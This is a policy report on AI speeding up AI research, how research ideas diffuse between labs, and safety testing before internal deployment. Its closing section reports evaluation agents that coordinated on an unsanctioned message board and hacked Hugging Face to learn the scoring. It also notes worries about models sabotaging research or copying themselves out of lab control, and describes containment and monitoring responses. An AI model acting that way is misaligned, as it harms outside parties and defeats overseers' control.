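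The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is probably too large for rating errors to explain all of it. But Claude is rating its own work, and a share of tasks can't be converted into a gain in speed. If the tasks Claude leads used to take 26% of staff time and now took none, the work would go at most 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The true gain could be larger, since Claude also helps with most of the other tasks, or much smaller, if the tasks it leads were never the ones delaying a model.

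EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reported that AI-driven work used about 12% of Anthropic's research and development compute in one week of July, and safety work about 6%. So people may still be directing most of the compute-intensive experiments.

The figures for code are even larger. In a securities filing in October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code in September. Engineers contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts the second-quarter figure at eight times and warns that even this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

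If the two figures measure the same thing, code per engineer rose more than fivefold from one quarter to the next. Anthropic's next two top models, Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, still came out at about the usual interval, 84 and 69 days after their predecessors.

Kwa, a researcher at METR, thinks the growth in code is still evidence about research. If work other than coding were a strict bottleneck, faster coding could raise the amount of code only up to a limit. Suppose coding used to take half of an engineer's time and every project needs coding and other work in fixed proportions. If coding then became instant, the engineer could finish at most twice as many projects and write twice as much code. Growth of eight times or more means something else changed too. AI may have sped up the other work, or engineers may now write a lot of code they once wouldn't have thought worth writing.

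### Has AI made progress faster?

In a March 2026 survey of Anthropic staff, the median estimate among 130 researchers was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic thought the true gain was somewhat lower. METR (2026) had little confidence in an earlier Anthropic staff survey because of its small sample and framing, and because METR's own past research had shown that people judge such gains badly.

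METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October 2026, with access to internal data and about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). On Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the rate of progress was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

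This seems to conflict with Epoch AI's finding that progress has been steady since late 2024. But METR could also count models that Anthropic had not released. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that someone who looks only at the public models can still see one jump at Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress.

METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders can't check this estimate because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR is confident the cause isn't faster growth in training compute. But more compute for experiments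 could be part of the cause. If AI lets researchers try ten times as many ideas, a sensible lab also buys more compute to test them.

Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a machine-written article, summarises one critic's attempt to divide the credit between AI and compute. The critic assumes that progress depends on labour to the power 0.55 and on research compute to the power 0.45, and that Anthropic increased both in proportion. Of the 80% credited to AI, 44% then remains and 36% goes to compute. The assumption of proportional growth favours compute, because chips are scarce and Anthropic may not have been able to buy that many. Still, it would be wrong to treat the 80% as a measurement.

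Progress can also speed up for reasons unrelated to AI systems doing research. The acceleration that Epoch AI found in 2024 roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and a new emphasis on reinforcement learning. At that time, Claude wrote only a few per cent of Anthropic's code.

If AI really has doubled the pace, it must have sped up researchers by much more than two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's estimate:

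1. Capability depends on both training compute and algorithms. If training compute grows as before, algorithms have to improve about two to three times as fast to double the overall pace.
2. Better algorithms require researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If both matter equally and only labour speeds up, the gain is the square root of the increase in labour. Labour must therefore rise four- to ninefold.
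3. The easiest discoveries come first, so keeping up the new pace takes even more labour. Cotra's final guess is about tenfold.

Informal reports from Anthropic staff give a similar figure, about twelvefold. But the conversion from faster labour to faster progress is very uncertain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests that a fivefold speed-up of labour would be enough to double progress, while Anthropic had estimated that doubling progress would take roughly ten times the gain it was then seeing.

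Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of the pace of research due to AI as a threshold. In August, the company said publicly that AI had made its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's private central estimate was just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A rule with a similar trigger would need someone other than the lab to measure the speedup.

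### The argument from release dates

In June 2026, Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, proposed a test that outsiders can apply. He argued that if AI can improve itself even in a limited way, labs that benefit should release products and models more and more often. He saw this only at Anthropic and OpenAI. SwiftAlerts found the same pattern in its count of releases, but noted that more funding, better management or a decision to ship more often would also produce it.

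Money is a serious rival explanation. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* puts frontier companies' revenue growth (excluding Gemini) at 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualized eightfold so far in 2026. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold. That money pays for the chips and staff that let a lab run more projects at once.

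The effect of staff on development speed is harder to isolate, because good researchers want to work at labs that are doing well. In one week of June 2026, Noam Shazeer, who co-invented the transformer design behind today's language models, joined OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper left Google DeepMind for Anthropic. These moves came too late to explain the earlier increase in releases, but they may help both labs stay ahead.

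Labs' choice to ship more often probably explains much of the shortening of development cycles. Segreto describes a "one-time unlock" in which labs stopped saving improvements for an annual flagship and began selling them in smaller pieces. A lab can make that change without speeding up its research, but only once.

The timing also counts against Mollick's argument. The median interval between Anthropic's top models shortened most in 2025, when Claude led almost none of Anthropic's research. In 2026, the share Claude led rose to 26%, but the interval hardly changed. OpenAI's interval kept falling, so AI may have helped shorten it.

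Even at OpenAI, release intervals have not kept shrinking as some people expected. In February 2026, Marginal Revolution's *Recursive self-improvement from AI models* noted that OpenAI had replaced its Codex model in under two months, and predicted that updates could soon come within a month. GPT-5.4 did follow GPT-5.3 Codex after 28 days, but the next three intervals were 49, 77 and 56 days.

None of this refutes METR's finding, because release dates are a poor measure of how fast research is going. A lab that makes faster progress can release bigger improvements at the same interval, or keep its best models for internal use.

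### What AI can shorten

AI has sped up coding and well-defined experiments the most. Anthropic regularly gives its models a program that trains a small AI model and asks them to make it run faster. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speed-up in May 2025 and Mythos Preview about a 52-fold speed-up in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. Claude can also shorten delays when something breaks. After a routine upgrade crashed tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude found the cause in about two hours, which Anthropic says would normally have taken two to three days.

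Choosing what to work on is harder to automate. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and asked its models for a better next step. A Claude judge preferred Opus 4.5's suggestion to the human's 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. The increase shows that Claude's judgment is improving, but not that it is better than the researchers', because Anthropic picked only cases in which the human had chosen badly.

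Chips still limit how fast a lab can pre-train a model. Better code can make each chip do more, but a lab can use the gain either to finish sooner or to train a larger model in the same time. The comparison of GPT-4 with Grok 3 suggests that labs prefer the larger model. New chip factories, power lines and data centres also take time to build, and Anthropic names chips and energy as possible limits on further progress.

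Developers can save time by having models write training examples for other models. But Epoch AI doubts that training on answers copied from another model can replace large-scale reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning takes time because someone has to build the tasks and the model has to attempt them.

The stages that AI does not speed up limit how much the whole cycle can shrink. As a rough example, suppose a cycle consists of six months of research and coding, three months of pre-training, and three months of post-training and testing. If AI makes the research and coding ten times as fast, the cycle shrinks from 12 months to 6.6, which is less than twice as fast. Even if research and coding took no time, the cycle would still last six months. Human review can also become a bottleneck, and Anthropic expects that it will if Claude writes code faster than people can read it. METR found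 no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that conclusion.

AI could also shorten pre-training indirectly by speeding up algorithmic progress, which makes long runs less worthwhile. If AI doubled the rate of algorithmic progress in Epoch AI's 2025 calculation, g would rise from 1.40 to about 2.50, and the limit on run length, 1/g, would fall from 8.6 months to 4.8. The large runs of recent years would still be shorter than that.

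For now, a lab that wants a new base model of the largest size has to allow about three months for pre-training alone. A point release has no comparable minimum, because the lab can stop post-training at any checkpoint that is good enough to sell.

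## How published research becomes proprietary technology

On 12 June 2017, researchers at Google posted a paper about a new kind of neural network for machine translation. The same day, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind posted one about teaching a simulated robot to do backflips by asking people which of two attempts looked better. About five and a half years after that, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which combined the two ideas. Anthropic released a rival, Claude, 104 days later.

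The adoption lag is the time from an idea's publication to its use in a lab's model. If it is long, regulators who read papers have time to prepare. The follow-on lag is the time from one lab's advance to a comparable result elsewhere. Holding back one lab does little to stop a capability from spreading when this lag is short.

| Idea | Published | First use in a lab's model | Adoption lag | Comparable result elsewhere | Follow-on lag |
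|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 12 Jun 2017 | GPT-1, Jun 2018 | 12 months | BERT (Google), Oct 2018 | 4 months |
| Learning from human preferences | 12 Jun 2017 | InstructGPT, Jan 2022 | 55 months | Anthropic's research assistant, Apr 2022 | 2.5 months |
| Scaling laws | Jan 2020 | GPT-3, May 2020 | 4 months | Gopher (DeepMind), Dec 2020 | 7 months |
| Chinchilla scaling | Mar 2022 | Chinchilla itself | zero, or less at other labs | LLaMA (Meta), Feb 2023 | 11 months |
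| Chain of thought | Jan 2022 | o1-preview, Sep 2024 | 31 months | DeepSeek-R1, Jan 2025 | 4 months |

All the ideas in the table succeeded, and someone picking promising papers in 2017 would probably have picked different ones. The table is therefore a rough guide to how long a successful idea takes to be adopted, but it doesn't help predict which ideas will succeed.

### From the transformer to GPT-3

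Earlier language networks read a sentence one word at a time, so extra chips did little to speed them up. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) proposed the transformer, which handles all the words at once. For each word, it scores how relevant every other word is, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses them to average the information attached to the words. This is mostly matrix multiplication, which AI chips do quickly and in parallel. After three and a half days of training on eight chips, the larger version set a single-model record for translating English into French.

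A year later, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues at OpenAI published *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*. They kept the half of the transformer that generates text and trained it to predict the next word in over 7,000 unpublished books. They then trained it briefly on labelled examples of each task, and it beat the previous best results on nine tasks out of twelve. OpenAI's contribution was the books and the two-stage training, with few changes to the network itself. Google followed four months later with BERT, a transformer trained in a similar way that did better on the same kind of test.

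After that, OpenAI mostly added scale. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Ziegler and colleagues, 2020) reports that GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model of its type. Training it took roughly 14,000 times as much compute as training the larger translation model of 2017. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* estimates that compute for the final run cost $12 million, or $49 million including preliminary experiments and failed attempts, though both figures could be off by a factor of two or three. The core team of 25 people found a bug in the filter meant to keep test questions out of the training data, but did not retrain the model because of the cost.

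Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and chips to build GPT-3. Rethink Priorities thinks they were held up because they hadn't realised how useful such a model would be, or how predictably it would improve with size. GPT-3 demonstrated both, and publicity about its abilities did more than anything else to speed up imitators. Without the published papers, another group might have needed about six months (with a range of one to eighteen months) to make the discovery. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, within seven months of the GPT-3 paper, but didn't announce it until a year later.

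Meta built OPT-175B as an explicit attempt to copy GPT-3, but did not release it until May 2022. Although OpenAI had published its method, hardware failures forced Meta's engineers to restart the training run manually at least 35 times. Meta still spent only about $6 million on compute, including the failures, which was roughly an eighth of what OpenAI spent on GPT-3, because chips had improved and other developers had released free software for large training runs.

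### Learning from human preferences

A good backflip is hard to define with a formula, but most people can recognise one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) therefore used human judgments to teach a simulated robot to do backflips. A person watched pairs of short clips of the robot and chose the better clip in each pair. A neural network called the reward model learned to predict these choices, and the robot then practised with the reward model scoring its attempts. The training needed about 900 comparisons, which took the person less than an hour.

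OpenAI took four and a half years to get from there to a commercial language model, mostly because no language model in 2017 was worth steering. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler and colleagues (2019) tried the method on a version of GPT-2. Their summarising model learned to copy whole sentences from the source text, which were accurate and easy for a hurried rater to check. In another run, a coding error reversed the sign of the reward, so while the researchers slept, training pushed the model towards the sexually explicit text that raters had marked lowest.

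InstructGPT became the default model for OpenAI's business customers on 27 January 2022. To train it, OpenAI had hired about 40 contractors to write good answers and rank the model's attempts. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) found that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter version to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. For the largest version, the extra training took only about 2% of the compute used to pre-train GPT-3, but the method also needed an expensive base model and a well-run supply of human judgments.

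Seventy-five days later, Anthropic described its own assistant trained this way. The company had more to work from than the published paper, because two of its founders, Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, had helped write the original paper on the method in 2017.

### Scaling laws and the Chinchilla result

A scaling law predicts how well a model will perform from its size and the amount of text it trains on. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) reported that the prediction errors of many small models fell along smooth curves as parameters, data and compute grew. OpenAI could therefore estimate how well a huge model would perform before paying to train it. GPT-3 came out four months after the paper, but the same people worked on both and had the results before anyone else. The lag between discovery and adoption was therefore longer than four months, and outsiders could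 see only part of it.

Training compute, C, is roughly six times the number of parameters, N, multiplied by the number of tokens, D:

C ≈ 6ND

With a fixed amount of compute, a lab has to choose between a larger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues recommended increasing model size in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.73, so ten times the compute calls for a model 5.4 times as large but only 1.9 times as much text. Two years later, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and concluded that parameters and text should grow equally, each by a factor of about 3.2 for ten times the compute. They tested this by training Chinchilla with about as much compute as Gopher.

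| Model | Parameters (billions) | Tokens (billions) | Tokens per parameter | 6ND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 | 300 | 1.7 | 3.15 × 10²³ |
| Gopher | 280 | 300 | 1.1 | 5.04 × 10²³ |
| Chinchilla | 70 | 1,400 | 20 | 5.88 × 10²³ |

Chinchilla beat Gopher on most tests with a quarter of the parameters, so it also needed less compute to run. Rethink Priorities estimates that Chinchilla's scaling rule cuts the compute needed for a model like GPT-3 by about two thirds.

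Buck Shlegeris, who heads the safety group Redwood Research, writes in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* that people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew about the Chinchilla scaling laws before DeepMind published them. If so, those labs could have had a negative adoption lag, meaning they used the laws to train models before the paper existed. Shlegeris gives no source, but the timing of GPT-4 fits. OpenAI finished pre-training it about seven months before its March 2023 release, and the run took 95 days, so it began around May 2022. That was about six weeks after the Chinchilla paper, which left very little time to redesign a run of that size. This evidence is only suggestive, because OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size or how much text it was trained on.

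Google described PaLM six days after the Chinchilla paper came out. PaLM had 540 billion parameters and was trained on 780 billion tokens, or 1.4 tokens per parameter. DeepMind, which developed Chinchilla, had the same parent company as Google, but its result either came too late to change PaLM's design or hadn't reached the right people. Meta released LLaMA eleven months after the Chinchilla paper. Its largest version had 65 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, almost the same ratio as Chinchilla, and performed about as well as Chinchilla.

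### From chain of thought to reasoning models

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) found that large models solve more problems if the prompt contains a few worked examples with the steps written out. On a set of school mathematics problems, PaLM's score rose from 18% to 57% without further training. Later updates to the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) taught this technique and a simpler one, adding "Let's think step by step" before the answer.

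OpenAI's advance with o1 was to train a model to reason this way by reinforcement learning. This required a strong base model, many problems and reliable ways to score the answers. OpenAI has not published the details. Shlegeris notes that the project, then called Q*, existed by November 2023, ten months before the release of o1-preview. He has also heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed its rivals already knew.

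DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days after o1-preview, with downloadable parameters and a paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). In its first experiment, DeepSeek rewarded the model for correct final answers and for laying out its reasoning in the right format. The model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71%, but its reasoning mixed languages and was hard to read. DeepSeek fixed this by training on several thousand readable examples first and adding more rounds of training afterwards. The paper also describes two methods that failed. One rewarded individual steps of reasoning, and the other searched through possible continuations, as game-playing programs do. Another lab could save a good deal of compute by reading about those failures.

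DeepSeek also had a head start, having published its reinforcement learning algorithm in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train and, more speculatively, that o1 took 4 × 10²⁵. R1 followed o1-preview by four months, but that gap understates how far behind DeepSeek was. OpenAI already had an early version in November 2023, about 14 months before R1.

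### What labs now withhold

The GPT-3 paper gave the model's size, its mix of training data and its main training settings. The open research group EleutherAI based GPT-NeoX-20B's settings on GPT-3's because it lacked the resources to search for better ones. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave none of this information, citing competition and safety. With o1, OpenAI went further and hid the model's raw reasoning from paying users, who saw only a summary, and it again gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons.

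Google DeepMind has also restricted its papers. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that the lab had introduced stricter vetting and more bureaucracy for research papers, citing seven current and former scientists (recounted in The Next Web, *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). Papers on generative AI that the company considers strategically important can face a six-month embargo (Nolan, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, 2026). DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing.

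Labs have delayed papers this long before. Rethink Priorities estimates that OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper for four months and DeepMind held back the Gopher paper for nine, in both cases partly to delay wide access to a powerful model. But DeepMind now has a standing rule, meant to keep rivals from benefiting.

A six-month embargo is short compared with most of the adoption lags above, but longer than most of the follow-on lags. It would have lasted longer than o1's public lead over R1. It is also about twice Google's median interval between top models in 2026, so Google may have used a method in two successive flagships by the time the paper appears.

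Researchers told the Financial Times that it had also become harder to publish work exposing weaknesses in Google's products. For a safety regulator, this may be worse than the new rules' embargo, because outsiders may have no other way to learn about a weakness that the company found in private, whereas a competitor can often rediscover a training trick.

### How methods get out

Researchers take what they know to their next employer. All eight authors of the transformer paper had left Google by 2023. Nolan reports figures from Zeki Data, a firm that used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. Of those who left Google DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

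Zeki also counted how many such people each lab hired for every one it lost. In 2025, the ratio was 22 for Anthropic and 5.7 for OpenAI. DeepMind's fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026. So Anthropic probably learns more from its rivals' former staff than its rivals learn from Anthropic's. But a fast-growing company will have a high ratio even if its employees are as likely to leave as anyone else's, so the figures exaggerate the difference.

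Zeki's researchers suspect that DeepMind's publication rules made it less attractive to scientists. Staff gave Nolan several other reasons for the departures, including better pay elsewhere and frustration with Google's position in the AI race. But if Zeki's researchers are right, the six-month embargo partly undermines its own purpose, because scientists who leave can take their methods with them well before it ends.

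A product release also shows competitors what is possible, even when the lab doesn't explain how the product works. Once OpenAI had shown that longer reasoning made a model much better at mathematics, other labs knew that the approach was worth a large budget. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners achieved soon after the first runner did. It also cites AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. A small academic team nearly reproduced it within seven months of its release, despite limited public information.

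Companies that release open-weight models often publish reports on their methods, and the best-funded labs read them too. OpenAI and Google can use both DeepSeek's reinforcement learning algorithm and its more efficient form of attention. Epoch AI therefore doubts that copying mainly helps labs with less compute. Even a lab that understood a rival's new method on the day of release would need about three months for a training run, and the rival would keep improving in the meantime.

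The fastest way to catch up may be to train on a rival's outputs. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude, and Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have obtained as many as 100 billion tokens. A twenty-fifth of that was enough to pass R1's reasoning on to smaller models. A lab can do this without knowing how its rival trained the model, so keeping training methods secret doesn't prevent it.

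Copying outputs works much better for some abilities than for others. After training on R1's answers, a model with only 1.5 billion parameters scored 83.9% on MATH, a set of competition problems, compared with R1's 97.3%. On GPQA, a science test with four options per question, it scored 33.8%, not much better than guessing, while R1 scored 71.5%. Epoch AI guesses that training on rivals' outputs can reduce the compute a lab needs across a broad range of tasks by a factor of several, but probably not by a factor of ten. Labs could also prevent this copying by offering their best models only to selected customers.

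### The open-weight gap

Together, these leaks determine how soon anyone can download a model as good as the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that on 3 December 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best public closed models, and that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) found a gap in cybersecurity twice as long as the one Raschka calculated for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

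One possible reason for the longer gap is that open-weight developers concentrate on the skills that popular benchmarks measure. Whatever the cause, a regulator worried about hacking should use the cybersecurity figure, because a general score is weak evidence of whether a model can break into a computer network.

The gap between closed models and downloadable ones limits what a government can achieve by making one lab add safeguards. Suppose a lab successfully blocks requests for something dangerous that its closed model can do. If the general gap applies, anyone can download a model with a similar ability about three months later and remove its safeguards. In cybersecurity, defenders might have half a year, which is enough time to repair some of the weaknesses the closed model has found but hardly enough to pass a law.

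Both estimates start from public releases, so they leave out anything labs have kept private. Shlegeris warns that the gap in capability understates how far behind open-weight developers' methods are, because those developers have probably trained on closed models' outputs. If the leading labs stopped selling access to their best models, the gap in capability could widen quickly.

### How much do outsiders miss?

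Shlegeris thinks labs currently have few important secrets. He estimates that a job inside a frontier lab would be as useful to his safety work as knowing today everything he would otherwise know roughly two and a half months from now. Lab employees he asked gave a similar median, though nobody has done a proper survey.

He argues that open-weight models could not be so close behind, with less compute and worse data, if the leading labs had many powerful techniques of their own. Employees also know mainly their own company's secrets, and competition now pushes labs to release most models soon after finishing them. ChatGPT's success astonished even people who had worked on it, and DeepSeek's V3 model was better than most staff at American labs had expected.

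The estimate is Shlegeris's guess about his own position, and he is unusually well informed. He talks to lab researchers all the time and sometimes hears things that sound like leaks. An official without those contacts would gain more from inside access. The estimate also combines very different kinds of information. Shlegeris rates algorithms as the least important thing insiders know. He thinks insiders know much more than outsiders about how labs train models to behave well, what goes wrong, and how their companies treat evidence of a problem. A safety regulator would want this information, and open-weight models reveal almost none of it.

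Shlegeris expects the insiders' advantage to shrink for a while and then perhaps grow a great deal. If AI speeds up one lab's research enough to put it clearly ahead, the lab will be under less pressure to release its models and can keep the best ones for research. Gossip may also dry up. If research moves faster, outsiders who are two months behind will have missed more. Epoch AI also expects labs with the best models to be able to use them to pull further ahead of their rivals.

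There are already signs of secrecy, such as Anthropic's decision not to release Claude Mythos Preview and its redactions to METR's assessment. Yet Anthropic published test results for Mythos Preview about a month after it began using the model internally. Epoch AI found in April 2026 that open models had stayed a roughly constant distance behind the frontier, and Raschka's December figure of three months would be surprising if the leading labs were accumulating large secrets. But if a lab kept its best work entirely to itself, that work would not affect the comparison, so the evidence is weakest for the most worrying kind of secrecy.

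Some discoveries are also harder to keep secret than others. "Use more text for the same compute" and "reward correct answers" each fit in a sentence, so a rival can act on a rumour of either. But if AI agents find thousands of small improvements to one lab's own code, no departing employee could remember them all, although rivals with good agents and enough compute for the experiments might find many of the same improvements. It therefore seems more likely that secrecy will grow as AI takes over research than that today's small gap will last, though open-weight releases should slow the change.

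### What a regulator can learn from papers

Evaluators can learn from papers what to test long before a lab builds the method into a product. From January 2022, more than two and a half years before o1-preview, anyone testing a large model could learn, without access to a lab, that its score might depend heavily on whether the prompt asked for reasoning. A test without such a prompt might miss an ability that users would soon discover.

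Scaling laws can forecast a model's prediction error before it is trained. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final error from runs that used at most one ten-thousandth of its compute. A regulator who knew a lab's compute budget and had results from its small runs could check such a forecast before the large run began. However, the forecast would cover only how well the model predicts text, and nobody can tell from that whether the model will help someone make a weapon.

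Published work also helps regulators decide what to ask a lab. The R1 paper appeared too late to help reviewers of o1-preview, but it gave evaluators a detailed account of how to train a reasoning model, including which rewards to use and what can go wrong. Evaluators could then ask other labs whether they rewarded models only for correct answers and whether the written reasoning stayed readable. A good report on an open-weight model can thus improve the review of closed models whose developers publish nothing comparable.

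Papers are least useful to a regulator after a lab has made an idea work but before it releases the result. A regulator who read every published paper would have known about chain of thought 31 months before o1-preview was released, and would have had full instructions for building a reasoning model four months after the release. But OpenAI had an early version for ten months or more without disclosing it, and the regulator would have had to ask OpenAI to learn about it during that time.

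## Internal use and safety testing before release

OpenAI finished pre-training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and it worked on o1 for about ten months before customers could try it. These intervals measure different things. OpenAI still had to post-train GPT-4 during those seven months, and it involved outside experts early. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* quotes the system card, in which OpenAI says it began recruiting them in August 2022. Shlegeris counts o1's ten months from the first sign of the Q* project, so they probably include a period when OpenAI had a promising method but no finished model.

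The dates for Claude Mythos Preview are firmer. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), staff could start using an early version on 24 February 2026. Anthropic announced the model 42 days later, on 7 April, and offered it only to selected organisations that maintain important software. The public got access on 9 June through Claude Fable 5, which The Next Web describes as a version of Mythos with guardrails against high-risk requests in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. By then Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos for 105 days, one and a half times the company's median interval between top models in 2026.

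Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) lists research, model training and security among the internal uses of Mythos Preview, some of them without frequent human involvement. The model could not manage access controls, but it had the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions that the company was assessing. Before allowing wide internal use, Anthropic spent 24 hours reviewing whether the model was likely to damage internal systems, its first such review. The company took about six more weeks to decide on release.

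Both 42 and 105 days are shorter than GPT-4's seven months, but a lab can also choose never to release a model. In August 2026, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had an internal model that appeared more powerful than Mythos. In November, Mills's *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026) cited more than two dozen sources and reported staff fears that some internal models should never be released. A check triggered by a planned release would not apply to such a model, even if the lab used it heavily.

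### Danger before release

In January 2025, when most labs' safety policies concentrated on tests just before public release, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued that such tests come too late. A powerful model can harm people who never use it, whereas most of the risk from a car or a toy falls on its buyers, so testing those products before sale makes sense. Thieves could steal the model from the lab, employees could misuse it in secret, or the model could pursue goals that nobody intended, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself to computers outside the company's control.

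Theft is harder to undo than the other two risks. A lab can withdraw a model from customers or stop using it internally, but as long as the trained parameters exist, somebody can steal them. METR therefore wanted better security before labs developed more powerful models. It also asked for forecasts of what future models could do, tests for dangerous capabilities before wide internal use, and monitoring of that use. It still thought tests before release were probably necessary.

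In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, an outside company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. METR's investigation in August found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to do so mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

This breach is close to METR's third worry, because a lab's models harmed another company by acting on their own and public access played no part. We can learn little from it about theft or misuse by staff. It also exposes a weakness in the advice to test earlier, because the testing itself caused the harm. To find out how well a model can hack, a lab has to let it try to hack something. If the lab runs that test earlier, the danger comes earlier too, unless the test environment contains the model.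 METR's advice on security and monitoring fits this case better than its advice on early testing.

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation group Apollo Research, concluded that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm". Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* quotes him and Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, who thinks it is hard to build a secure box for something much smarter than its builders.

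OpenAI responded mainly with containment. According to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company encrypted checkpoints and began monitoring all tool-using work by Astra models, with people on call who can stop it. Astra had to pass alignment tests and then undergo a period of restricted use before OpenAI made it widely available to staff as a coding agent. OpenAI paused any work that didn't comply. Anthropic has also tightened security. Fortune (2026) reported in September that the company had cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default and had moved about 150 product engineers to security work, a change that began in April, before the breach. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune that Anthropic's temporary slowdowns were a good first step, but that the whole frontier needed "predictable,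 verifiable pacing".

### A waiting period for internal use

A fixed wait before internal use could make the pace more predictable. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) proposes that a lab file a digital fingerprint of each checkpoint with an auditor, then use the checkpoint only for safety testing for a set number of days. The wait would start at 10 days and might later rise to 90, because some problems, such as those that appear when many agents work together, take longer to find. It would apply only to models substantially more capable than the last one to complete a wait. In an emergency, the auditor could clear a particular checkpoint early.

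The lab could keep training the model in the meantime. annawang considered blocking that too, but thought labs would then submit fewer checkpoints for testing.

If Anthropic had filed its early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, a 10-day wait would have delayed internal use until 6 March, and a 90-day wait until 25 May, 48 days after Anthropic announced the model. A 10-day wait looks tolerable, but 90 days is longer than the median interval between top models at either OpenAI or Anthropic in 2026, so staff would often have to work with a model worse than one customers could already get from a rival. Neither wait would have prevented the Hugging Face breach, because the proposal exempts safety testing.

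Anthropic has begun trying milder versions of this. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that Anthropic limited staff use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. The company also paused general releases of new frontier models until it improved its filters against misuse, and will experiment with a two-week wait before using frontier models to train future ones.

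CyberScoop's headline describes the six weeks as a delay to a release, which seems to be a mistake. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes an essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Staff can usually go on using a model whose release is delayed, but when a lab delays pre-training, there is no new model yet to steal, misuse or lose control of. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. In the same essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects a general halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable.

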